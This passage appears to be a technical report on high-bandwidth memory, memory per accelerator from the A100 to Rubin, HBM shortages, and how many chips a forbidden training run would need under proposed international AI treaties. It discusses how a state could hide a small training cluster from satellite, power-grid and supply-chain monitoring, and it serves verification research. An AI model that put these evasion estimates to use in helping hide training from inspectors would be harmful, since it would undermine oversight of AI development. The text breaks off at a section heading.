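# High-bandwidth memory, minimum chip counts for frontier AI training, and memory supply as a point of verification

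## What high-bandwidth memory is and why the number of chips matters

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked computer memory that sits beside the processor in most chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. It holds the numbers that make up a model while the processor works on them, and delivers them several times faster than ordinary computer memory. Only three companies make HBM at a globally competitive scale, mostly in a handful of East Asian plants, according to *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026).

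Researchers have drafted international agreements under which states would stop training AI models above a certain scale. Any such agreement needs a way to detect a state that continues in secret. HBM affects how hard this is because a model in training has to be held in memory, usually HBM. The more HBM each chip has, the fewer chips are needed to hold the same model, and a smaller set of chips is easier to hide.

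### Inside an accelerator package

An accelerator, commonly called an "AI chip", is a single package containing a processor for AI work and its memory. The package protects the silicon, connects it to a circuit board and carries away heat. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is common enough that analysts use it as a unit of computing speed. A cluster of "1,000 H100-equivalents" is as fast as 1,000 H100s, whatever chips it contains.

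At the centre of the package lies the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The HBM stacks stand right against its edges. Each stack is a small tower of DRAM, the same basic kind of memory as in a laptop, with 8, 12 or 16 very thin layers on top of a base die that handles traffic between the tower and the processor. Thousands of vertical connections, which engineers call through-silicon vias, run through the layers themselves. Data therefore goes straight up and down the tower and never has to travel round the edges of the dies, as Micron's *High-bandwidth memory* explains. (Micron, one of the three producers, calls the base die a "logic die" as well, a name that otherwise belongs to the processor.)

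Between the stacks and the logic die runs a great deal of wiring. A single stack of HBM3E, the generation before the current HBM4, needs more than a thousand wires to the processor next to it, and Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, point out that neither a circuit board nor the ordinary base of a chip package can carry wires that dense. So the stacks and the logic die sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab with much finer wiring. HBM4 doubles the width of the connection. (In July 2026 the standards body JEDEC published a variant with a narrower, faster connection that does without a silicon interposer, so this part of the anatomy may change.)

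A package's geometry limits how much memory it can hold. Long wires add delay and use more energy, so the memory stacks have to touch the edge of the logic die. Only two of the die's four edges are free for them, since the other two carry connections to the rest of the system. Once those edges are full, a designer who wants more memory has to add layers to the stacks, fit more data into each layer, or enlarge the package.

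### Capacity and bandwidth

The capacity of an accelerator's memory is how much data it holds, in gigabytes (GB). Its bandwidth is how much data reaches the processor each second, in terabytes per second (TB/s). The two are easy to confuse. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) compares the chip to a factory in which HBM is both the stockroom and the conveyor belt. Capacity is the size of the stockroom, and bandwidth is the speed of the belt.

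Micron's 12-layer HBM4 stack holds 36 GB and transfers more than 2.8 TB/s. At that rate, the processor could read everything in the stack nearly 80 times a second. The previous generation also held 36 GB but had less than half the bandwidth, so bandwidth can rise sharply without any increase in capacity.

If the accelerators have too little memory capacity to hold the model, the developer must add more of them or keep part of the model somewhere slower. If they have too little memory bandwidth, the run can proceed, but the logic dies sit idle part of the time waiting for data. An estimate of the smallest number of chips that could train a given model therefore uses capacity to determine whether the run can start and bandwidth to determine how long it would take.

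### What a training run consists of

A language model is a very large set of learned numbers called parameters. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one part of the model influences another, and people often use the two words interchangeably. A leading model has hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believe" and "able".

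In a training run, the model processes a huge body of text in batches. For each batch, the accelerators compute the model's prediction for each next token, work backward to find how changing each parameter would have improved the predictions, and then adjust all the parameters slightly. A long run repeats this cycle a very large number of times, each time starting from the adjusted model, and every parameter has to stay in memory that a processor can access throughout the run.

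Most proposed rules would limit the amount of arithmetic, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on national competition in AI, treats total FLOP as a stock and FLOP per second as a flow. A chip that does a quadrillion (10¹⁵) FLOP per second, about the rated speed of an H100, does 86,400 quadrillion FLOP in a day of uninterrupted work. Real training runs achieve well under the rated speed. The share they achieve is called utilization, and 40% is a typical assumption.

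A simple formula gives the total for a run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The chip does about two, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction, and about four more in the backward step. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies the formula to a list of openly available models. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

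Qwen3-8B is a dense model, meaning that it uses nearly all its parameters to process every token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives this as the reason the formula suits dense models so well. Many recent models instead use a mixture of experts, in which large parts of the model consist of parallel blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Alibaba raised the number of experts from 128 to 512 between one Qwen generation and the next, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. A mixture-of-experts model therefore has both a total parameter count and an active one, which covers only the parameters that any one token uses. The formula uses the active count.

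A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to be kept in memory. Training a hypothetical model with a trillion total parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about three and a half times as much as for Qwen3-8B, but the model has 125 times as many parameters to store. A dense model with a trillion parameters would need the same memory for its weights as the hypothetical model, but twenty times the arithmetic. A limit on FLOP therefore does little to determine how much memory a forbidden run would occupy.

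The memory a model needs also depends on the number format. In a 16-bit format each parameter takes up two bytes, so a trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB. An 8-bit format halves that but rounds more coarsely. It also speeds up the arithmetic. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. Training also stores other values for each parameter, some of them in higher-precision formats, so a run needs more memory than the weights alone.

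### Why a verifier wants to know the smallest number

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses "verification" to mean any method that makes one party to an agreement more confident that the other is complying, usually by detecting violations. The most detailed set of rules so far is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training even a small model such as Qwen3-8B would exceed the upper limit. An international expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio estimated that the largest runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,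 Risks, and Safeguards*.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes chips and data centers as the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Algorithms and data leave almost no physical trace, so inspectors would look for chips. Scher and Abecassis's team call verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and because frontier development takes thousands of them. That argument is weaker if a forbidden training run needs only a hundred chips.

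The fewer chips a training run needs, the easier they are to buy and to divert unnoticed. The draft treaty puts the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a hundred cost about $3 million, which a mid-sized company could afford, and ten thousand cost over $300 million. On diversion, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from an inventory by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A thousand diverted chips would be too few to notice in a gap of that size, while a hundred thousand would be a tenth of it.

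A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat. The large arrays of cooling towers or water-cooled chillers that remove it look out of place on a building of such modest size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 or more, and that detection gets much harder below that. The evidence for the exact threshold is thin and comes largely from one open-source image classifier, which found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. However, these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. With deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to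 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Inspectors can also look for a cluster's electricity use, though there is some disagreement about how small a cluster this can reveal. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as some twenty American households. Ordinary businesses rarely have so flat a load, so Parshall thinks that even a cluster this small would stand out if it had its own meter. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic, and regard a load of 100 kilowatts as one among millions of mid-sized commercial customers. They differ largely because Parshall assumes access to trustworthy data from meters and grid equipment, which a government has at home but a rival government may well refuse to share. Parshall also concedes that a cluster behind the meter of a much larger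 customer does not show up directly, and that finding it would take physical inspections.

A cheater who uses fewer chips also needs more time. Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 20,000 H100s for two years, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, and would draw an average of 32 MW. With half as many chips, the same run would take four years. That leaves more time for an employee to disclose the run or for an inspector to visit the right building.

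There is a limit to how long a cheat can usefully stretch a training run, because hardware and methods keep improving. Past a certain length, a run that starts later on better equipment finishes first. Parshall, following an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, puts the longest run worth starting, in years, at one divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. That is about four and a half months at today's pace, and would be about two years under a treaty that slowed all three. Slowing progress therefore makes slow, small-scale cheating more worthwhile, though it also gives verifiers more time to catch it.

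The verifier wants to know the smallest number of accelerators that could complete a given forbidden training run in a time worth waiting for. A monitoring system that reliably finds clusters of that size will find larger ones too, but a system that detects only larger clusters could miss the run.

A training run that keeps everything in HBM needs at least as many accelerators as the larger of two minimums. The memory minimum is the fewest accelerators whose combined HBM can hold the run, and it falls as each accelerator carries more memory. The compute minimum is the fewest that can finish the run in a given time, and extra memory capacity does not in itself make a chip faster. More memory per chip therefore helps a cheat use fewer chips only when the memory minimum is the larger of the two.

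Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for secret data centers, partly because the supply chain is so narrow. HBM might give inspectors another place to count, since its makers produce it separately and it joins the logic die only in packaging. But logic production is even more concentrated, with TSMC of Taiwan fabricating almost all advanced logic dies, while three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make HBM. Any argument that memory is easier to monitor than logic would have to rest on other grounds, such as how hard it would be for a state to make HBM in secret, or how closely inspectors could match the stacks that leave the factories against those in finished accelerators.

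## How memory per accelerator has grown since the A100

Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for training large models in the early 2020s, went on sale in 2020 with 40 GB of HBM. Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in volume in 2026, carries 288 GB. Nvidia planned to release a successor, Rubin Ultra, in 2027 with about 1,000 GB. Memory then became so scarce that, if press reports are right, Rubin Ultra may have less than Rubin.

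### How stacks add up to capacity and bandwidth

An accelerator's capacity is the product of three numbers:

capacity = stacks per package × layers per stack × gigabytes per layer

Rubin has eight memory stacks, each with 12 layers of 3 GB, so its capacity is 8 × 12 × 3 = 288 GB. Nvidia counts 12 chips in each Rubin on its specification page. Eight are the memory stacks, and 3dtested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* describes the other four as two large logic dies and two dies that handle traffic in and out of the package.

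Bandwidth depends on how many data connections, or pins, each stack has and how fast each pin runs:

bandwidth = stacks × pins per stack × bits per second per pin ÷ 8

Memory bandwidth in bytes per second is the number of data pins times the bits per second each pin carries, divided by eight. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins, twice as many as stacks of earlier generations. Nvidia lists Rubin's bandwidth as 19.2 TB/s, so each of its 16,384 pins carries about 9.4 billion bits per second. The H100 has five working stacks with 1,024 pins each, and at about 5.2 billion bits per second per pin, its bandwidth is 3.35 TB/s.

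The number of layers in a memory stack affects its capacity but not its bandwidth. An 8-layer stack holds a third less than a 12-layer one, but it has as many pins and can deliver data just as fast. A designer who is short of memory can therefore use stacks with fewer layers, giving up capacity while keeping all the bandwidth.

Patel and colleagues note that a new generation of HBM brings faster pins and denser layers. Adding stacks raises capacity and bandwidth, but the logic dies have limited edge space, so a package with many more stacks usually needs more or larger logic dies.

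### From the A100 to Rubin

The table gives rated figures for Nvidia's training chips since 2020 and for recent chips from four other designers. One PFLOP/s is a quadrillion (10¹⁵) FLOP per second. The speeds are "dense", meaning that the chip does every multiplication. Makers often also advertise a "sparse" speed, which can be twice as high because it assumes the chip can skip many zeros.

| Chip | Year | Stacks × layers × GB per layer | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Dense 16-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | GB per PFLOP/s |
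|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, 40 GB | 2020 | 5 × 8 × 1 | 40 | 1.6 | 0.31 | 128 |
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB | 2020 | 5 × 8 × 2 | 80 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 256 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 5 × 8 × 2 | 80 | 3.35 | 0.99 | 81 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 6 × 8 × 3 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.99 | 143 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 8 × 8 × 3 | 192 | 8 | 2.5 | 77 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 8 × 12 × 3 | 288 | 8 | 2.5 | 115 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 8 × 12 × 3 | 288 | 19.2 | 4.0 | 72 |
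| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 8 × 12 × 3 | 288 | 8 | 2.5 | 115 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2025 | 8 × 8 × 3 | 192 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 83 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2025 | 4 × 12 × 3 | 144 | 4.9 | 0.67 | 215 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 8 × 8 × 2 | 128 | 3.2 | about 0.78 | about 164 |

Usable capacity can be slightly below the total in the stacks, which is why the H200 has 141 GB rather than 144 GB. The B200 and B300 rows in the table describe the versions in Nvidia's large rack systems, and the versions for ordinary eight-chip servers are a little slower. Huawei publishes little about its chips, so its row is based on outside estimates.

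From the first A100 to Rubin, capacity rose about sevenfold, while bandwidth and 16-bit speed each rose a little more than twelvefold. Over those six and a quarter years, capacity grew about 37% a year and the other two about 50% a year. Measured from the 80 GB A100, which followed the original within months, capacity has grown only about 25% a year.

Even that growth came in large part from putting more logic dies in each package. The A100, H100 and H200 have one logic die each, and Nvidia's chips from the B200 onward have two. Capacity per logic die fell from 141 GB on the H200 to 96 GB on the B200. It has been 144 GB since the B300, barely more than the H200 had in 2024.

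The last column shows memory per unit of computing speed. It fell by a factor of about three between the 80 GB A100 and the H100, because Nvidia tripled the speed and kept the memory capacity the same. It recovered with the H200, which has the H100's logic and more memory, fell again with the B200, recovered with the B300 and fell again with Rubin. Each new logic design brought a large jump in speed, and a version with the same logic and more memory followed a year or two later. A trend fitted to two points in this series therefore depends heavily on which two are chosen.

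In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin has 72 GB per PFLOP/s, not far below the H100's 81. But Nvidia no longer puts most of its effort into 16-bit speed. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel's analysis, calculates that Rubin is about 1.6 times as fast as the B200 in 16-bit formats and about 3.5 times as fast in 8-bit and 4-bit ones. In 8-bit arithmetic, the H100 has about 40 GB per PFLOP/s and Rubin about 16. A developer who can train in 8-bit therefore has much more arithmetic per gigabyte than the table suggests.

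Among recent chips, Amazon's and Huawei's have the most memory per unit of speed, mainly because their logic is slow. Amazon's Trainium3 has half as much memory as Rubin but does about a sixth as much 16-bit arithmetic. AMD may have the most memory in one package. Wccftech reported that AMD's MI450 would have up to 432 GB, as much as twelve of Rubin's memory stacks would hold. It also relayed a claim by the Taiwanese analysts Fubon Research that Nvidia was redesigning Rubin in response, but Rubin's capacity stayed at 288 GB.

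### How much HBM has shipped

The total amount of HBM in the world's accelerators has grown much faster than the amount in each one. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped so far have a combined memory bandwidth of about 70 million TB/s, equal to that of about 21 million H100s, and that this total has been growing roughly fourfold a year. If bandwidth per chip grows by half each year, the number of chips must be nearly tripling, so most of the increase comes from more chips rather than more bandwidth per chip.

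For each quarter, Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei shipped, then multiplies each estimate by the bandwidth of that type. Nvidia's Hopper generation is harder to calculate because the company's accounts combine the H100 with the H200, which has 43% more bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes that the H200's share rose along an S-shaped curve. It draws many possible curves at random and gives more weight to those that agree with six pieces of public evidence.

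Some of that evidence is indirect. A US export rule of January 2026 capped H200 sales to China at half of cumulative US sales, and Bloomberg reported that up to a million could go there, which implies that Nvidia had made about two million. Epoch AI puts the H200's share at about 5% for the second quarter of 2024, because mass production began only at the end of that quarter, and at about 85% by the first quarter of 2025. One check is a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had sold four million Hopper chips by October 2025, a figure that Epoch AI reads as excluding China.

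Epoch AI gives 90% ranges of 68 to 75 million TB/s for the total and 4.0 to 4.5 for yearly growth. These ranges come from testing only the choice of which variant of each chip to count, so they probably understate the full uncertainty. The memory figures for Huawei's and Amazon's chips are also estimates. The total leaves out smaller makers such as Cerebras and Groq, and includes any shipped chips that have since failed or never left a warehouse. Even an error of a few percent would be large for a verifier trying to account for every stack, because one percent of the total is as much bandwidth as 200,000 H100s have.

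Shipments have accelerated since. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia vice-president Ian Buck said the company was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. In *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, a report from the Korean outlet iNews24, 박 (2026) calculates that 1,000 racks need 576,000 stacks of HBM4, since each rack holds 72 Rubin chips with a total of 576 stacks. The combined bandwidth of these 576,000 stacks is about 1.4 million TB/s, so one month's shipments equal 2% of Epoch AI's total.

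### Why memory ran short

Demand on this scale has made memory the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory rose from roughly half of the four leading US designers' spending on logic, memory, packaging and other parts in early 2024 to about two-thirds by late 2025. Total spending on parts rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

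TSMC's capacity to package logic dies and memory stacks together limited accelerator production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded that capacity, and the shortage moved to HBM during 2025 as Nvidia and Google released chips with much more of it. By the second half of that year, the four designers were taking nearly all the world's HBM supply.

AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic capacity in 2024 and 2025, so their designers could outbid phone and laptop makers for some of the rest. Almost all HBM already goes into AI chips, so there are hardly any buyers outside AI to outbid, and increasing the supply requires new production lines. Epoch AI expected the HBM bottleneck to last through 2027, with all three producers effectively sold out. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new lines at SK Hynix and the lithography machines for them.

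Growth in memory per chip had helped to cause the shortage. In 2026 the shortage began to affect the chips.

### Rubin's lower bandwidth

Nvidia's published figures confirm one change, to the memory's speed. An early plan for Rubin had each pin running at 6.4 billion bits per second, for a total of about 13 TB/s. By the time Nvidia presented the platform in January 2026, it had raised the target to 22 TB/s, or about 10.7 billion bits per second per pin. A copy of Nvidia's product page that the cloud company Spheron made on August 16 still shows 22 TB/s. By the end of October, the figure was 19.2 TB/s. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, describes this change as a quiet edit to the specification sheet.

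The reduction of about 13% lowers the bandwidth needed from each stack from 2.75 TB/s to 2.4 TB/s, and it leaves Rubin with 2.4 times the total bandwidth of the B300. Micron rates its HBM4 stacks at more than 2.8 TB/s, so the earlier target left very little margin even with Micron's parts, and the new target leaves more.

PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian report on the same edit, found that the 72-chip rack kept its full memory capacity and computing speed. The eight-chip server version of Rubin lost more, with total memory falling from 2.3 TB to 2 TB and bandwidth from 176 to 130 TB/s. That comes to roughly 250 GB and 16 TB/s per chip, and a package with seven working stacks instead of eight would have 252 GB. Whatever the cause, the amount of memory per Rubin chip now depends on the version.

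### What happened to Rubin Ultra

Rubin Ultra was supposed to be a far larger step. Nvidia announced a package with four logic dies and 16 stacks of HBM4E, an improved HBM4, holding about 1 TB, or 64 GB per stack. Each stack could, for instance, have 16 layers of 4 GB. At its developer conference in early 2026, Nvidia displayed hardware with four logic dies and 1 TB of HBM4E.

The first reports that the design would shrink concerned its logic dies. In April, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's account that the factories were planning for two logic dies per package, not four. At the end of June, Shilov wrote in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (2026) that Nvidia had reportedly dropped the four-die version over manufacturing concerns. The Decoder,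 drawing on SemiAnalysis, said only the two-die version remained, with roughly half the computing performance in practice.

Reports of changes to Rubin Ultra's memory followed in August. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra as memory shortage* cites The Information, a technology news site, for the claim that Nvidia was testing versions with 192 GB and 256 GB, some with fewer than 16 stacks and some with HBM4 in place of HBM4E. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move from 12 layers per stack to eight. The most recent report, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026), is from late October and says that Samsung and SK Hynix aim to start shipping 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in volume in the second quarter of 2027, while Nvidia reconsiders Rubin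 Ultra's memory.

Nvidia's comments settle very little of this. In July, after SemiAnalysis reported that the Rubin Ultra rack would slip from 2027 to 2028, the company replied that "our roadmap is intact". Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that Huang had promised large volumes of the current product without addressing the delay. Neither remark is about memory, and both came before the reports of 192 GB and 256 GB versions.

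The reports all agree on the direction, and the plans of Samsung and SK Hynix suggest that 8-layer stacks have moved beyond the laboratory. But several of the reports rely on the same two outlets, SemiAnalysis and The Information, so they provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests. Companies also test many configurations that they never sell. Rubin Ultra seems likely to have well under 1 TB per package, but the exact figure is unsettled.

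The comparison is less dramatic than the headlines suggest because the number of logic dies also changes. Even if HBM were plentiful, halving the number of logic dies in a package would halve its memory, since the customer would buy two packages instead of one. Memory per logic die is the fairer comparison. In the table, the reduced versions are assumed to have two logic dies.

| Version | Logic dies | Capacity (GB) | GB per logic die |
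|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2 | 192 | 96 |
| B300 and Rubin | 2 | 288 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra as announced | 4 | about 1,024 | 256 |
| Rubin Ultra, larger test version | 2 | 256 | 128 |
| Rubin Ultra, smaller test version | 2 | 192 | 96 |

Cutting memory from 1,024 GB to 256 GB halves the memory per logic die, because the number of dies also halves. Both test versions still have less memory per die than Rubin, the chip they are supposed to improve on, and the smaller version only matches the B200 per die. If a two-die Rubin Ultra is about as fast as Rubin, the 192 GB version would have 48 GB per PFLOP/s, the lowest ratio of any chip considered here.

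The same confusion affects any count of "chips". In 2025 Nvidia planned to count each logic die as a separate GPU, so a rack with 72 packages would have been called NVL144. It later went back to counting packages and called the rack NVL72. A treaty that limits the number of accelerators would need to specify whether it counts packages or logic dies.

The smallest version's 192 GB can be explained by eight stacks of eight 3 GB layers, compared with the eight stacks of 12 that give Rubin 288 GB. The same supply of DRAM layers fills 50% more 8-layer stacks than 12-layer ones, so Nvidia could sell 50% more accelerators without reducing the bandwidth of each. Wang's September report also links the change to rising memory costs and a greater emphasis on bandwidth efficiency. Total memory would stay the same but be spread over more chips. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs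 with 2027 HBM supply*, points out that buyers might then have to reconsider how many chips they need for a large model.

### Prices and the length of the shortage

The only specific price forecast found for this report is from the investment research firm Bernstein, cited in a headline in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. Bernstein expected HBM4 to triple in price to $53 per gigabyte and a Vera Rubin rack to reach $9.1 million. At $53 per gigabyte, the memory would cost about $15,000 for one Rubin and about $1.1 million for a whole rack. It would cost about $54,000 per package for the original Rubin Ultra and about $10,000 for a 192 GB version.

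SK Hynix says the shortage of memory chips could last through 2030. In October 2026 it reported record quarterly revenue of 104.6 trillion won ($78 billion), 80% of it operating profit. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The forecast deserves some suspicion because customers who expect years of shortage are more willing to sign such agreements. The agreements are better evidence, since they show that large buyers are willing to commit for two years, though not through 2030.

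Investors seem less sure. SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since the middle of the year, amid fears that spending on AI data centers would slow. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, described the same worry in July, when investors began to ask whether the building boom would lead to an oversupply of DRAM. SK Hynix's own expansion is part of the reason. The company planned to spend at least 40 trillion won on new capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion the year before, and its new complex at Yongin in South Korea could add to supply from 2028.

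Both forecasts cover memory in general rather than HBM specifically, and a surplus of ordinary DRAM would not immediately become a surplus of HBM. Patel and colleagues explain that a producer can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but needs extra tools to make the vertical connections and prepare the layers for stacking. The disagreement between the forecasts hardly matters for Rubin Ultra, since Nvidia has to decide on the chip's memory before 2028, but it matters more for later chips. Nothing in the reports suggests that a 1 TB package has become impossible to build, so cheap HBM could bring the larger designs back within a generation.

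Developers have adapted to scarce memory before. Patel and colleagues observe that AI companies enlarge their models to fill whatever HBM is available. When a new chip has more, engineers relax their memory-saving techniques, such as storing numbers in fewer bits or moving the optimizer state to other memory, and they have to rediscover them once the extra memory is full. If capacity stayed flat for a few years, developers would have a strong reason to improve those techniques, and a secret training project could use them too.

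## How many chips it takes to hold a model in training

In a 16-bit format, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB, which fits in seven of today's 288 GB chips. Training the same model takes about 16 TB by the usual count, before any working space, because training keeps several other numbers for every weight. The memory minimum comes from one division, rounded up to a whole chip:

chips = (bytes per parameter × total parameters + activations) ÷ usable HBM per chip

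Activations are intermediate results the chips save while processing text. Usable HBM is the memory left after subtracting what real software wastes. A developer has some control over every term, so the same model can have quite different minimum chip counts.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

The language model GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, which occupy 3 GB in a 16-bit format. Yet standard software could not train it on a chip with 32 GB. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out where the memory went:

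| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit working copy | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Weight, 32-bit master copy | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The backward step produces the gradient, which measures in which direction, and how strongly, changing a parameter would affect the model's error. The chips compute with 16-bit weights because 16-bit arithmetic is fast. But a 16-bit number has only about three significant digits, so adding a very small correction often leaves it unchanged. The software therefore applies corrections to a 32-bit master copy and derives the 16-bit working copy from it.

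The two running averages belong to Adam, the most common optimizer. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. For each parameter, Adam computes:

average = β₁ × old average + (1 − β₁) × gradient

average square = β₂ × old average square + (1 − β₂) × gradient²

change = −step size × average ÷ √(average square)

Here β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below one. The first average smooths out noise between batches. Dividing by the square root of the second gives parameters with consistently small gradients larger updates than they would otherwise get. Both averages are needed for the next batch, so they stay in memory for the whole run. For GPT-2, 16 bytes per parameter adds up to 24 GB, and activations took the total past 32 GB.

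Published counts range from about 12 to 20 bytes per parameter because developers store these items in different formats. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, counted 20 because they kept both 16-bit and 32-bit copies of the gradients. Fujii, Watanabe and Yokota (2024), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator*, counted 18 because they kept only the 32-bit gradients, as Meta did for Llama 3. Storing Adam's averages in 16 bits reduces the standard count from 16 bytes to 12. For a trillion parameters, the highest and lowest counts differ by 8 TB.

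### Dividing the state among chips

Dividing 16 TB by the capacity of a chip assumes that the training state can be split across chips without duplication. In data parallelism, the simplest way to use many chips, every chip holds the whole model and processes its own part of the batch. The chips then average their gradients and all make the same update. This speeds up training but saves no memory. A 288 GB chip can hold the state of at most 18 billion parameters this way, regardless of how many chips are used, and that leaves no room for activations.

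Rajbhandari's team removed the duplicates in three stages. With P parameters and N chips, each chip stores:

- 4P + 12P/N bytes if the chips divide only the master weights and Adam's averages
- 2P + 14P/N bytes if they also divide the gradients
- 16P/N bytes if they divide the working weights too, which engineers call full sharding

For a trillion parameters, the first option leaves more than 4 TB on every chip and the second more than 2 TB, so only full sharding is useful on its own. Under full sharding, each chip permanently stores one slice of every layer. Just before computing a layer, the chips send one another their slices of its weights. Each chip assembles the complete layer, computes with it, and discards all but its own slice. The chips do this once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass.

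Full sharding saves memory but increases traffic between chips. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, calculates that full sharding over eight chips reduces the state of a 70-billion-parameter model from 1,120 GB per chip to 140 GB, but the chips exchange 1.5 times as much data as in plain data parallelism. By the same formulas, each chip training a trillion-parameter model would send about 6 TB for every update. A cluster with a slow network would spend much of its time waiting for data. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) calls full sharding inefficient on such systems and with small batches.

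The two older ways to divide a model are tensor parallelism and pipeline parallelism. Tensor parallelism splits each layer, so every chip holds a strip of each weight matrix and computes part of the layer's result. The chips have to exchange partial results within every layer, so engineers normally keep tensor parallelism within one server, where the links between chips are very fast. Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers into consecutive stages, and each group of chips runs one stage and passes its output to the next. This needs much less communication, but later groups sit idle while the pipeline fills and earlier ones while it empties. Smith's team gives the share of time in use as m ÷ (m + p − 1), for m small batches passing through p stages. With four times as many small batches as stages, that is about 81%.

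The training of Megatron-Turing, a dense model with 530 billion parameters, combined the two methods. One copy of the model occupied 280 A100s with 80 GB each, with each layer cut into eight strips and the layers divided into 35 stages. Those chips had 22.4 TB of memory in total, and the training state took up 10.6 TB.

Part of the gap between the formula and practice comes from extra copies of weights and gradients that engineers keep on purpose. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) breaks down the memory of a 256-chip setup for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 685 billion parameters. The master weights and Adam's averages take 32.1 GB per chip, which matches 12 bytes × 685 billion ÷ 256. The working weights and gradients take 36.4 GB per chip, although an even division would need at most 16 GB. The rest is presumably copies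 of the parts outside the experts, which such setups keep on many chips to avoid sending them between chips. A developer with too few chips could drop those copies and accept slower training.

### Activations and recomputation

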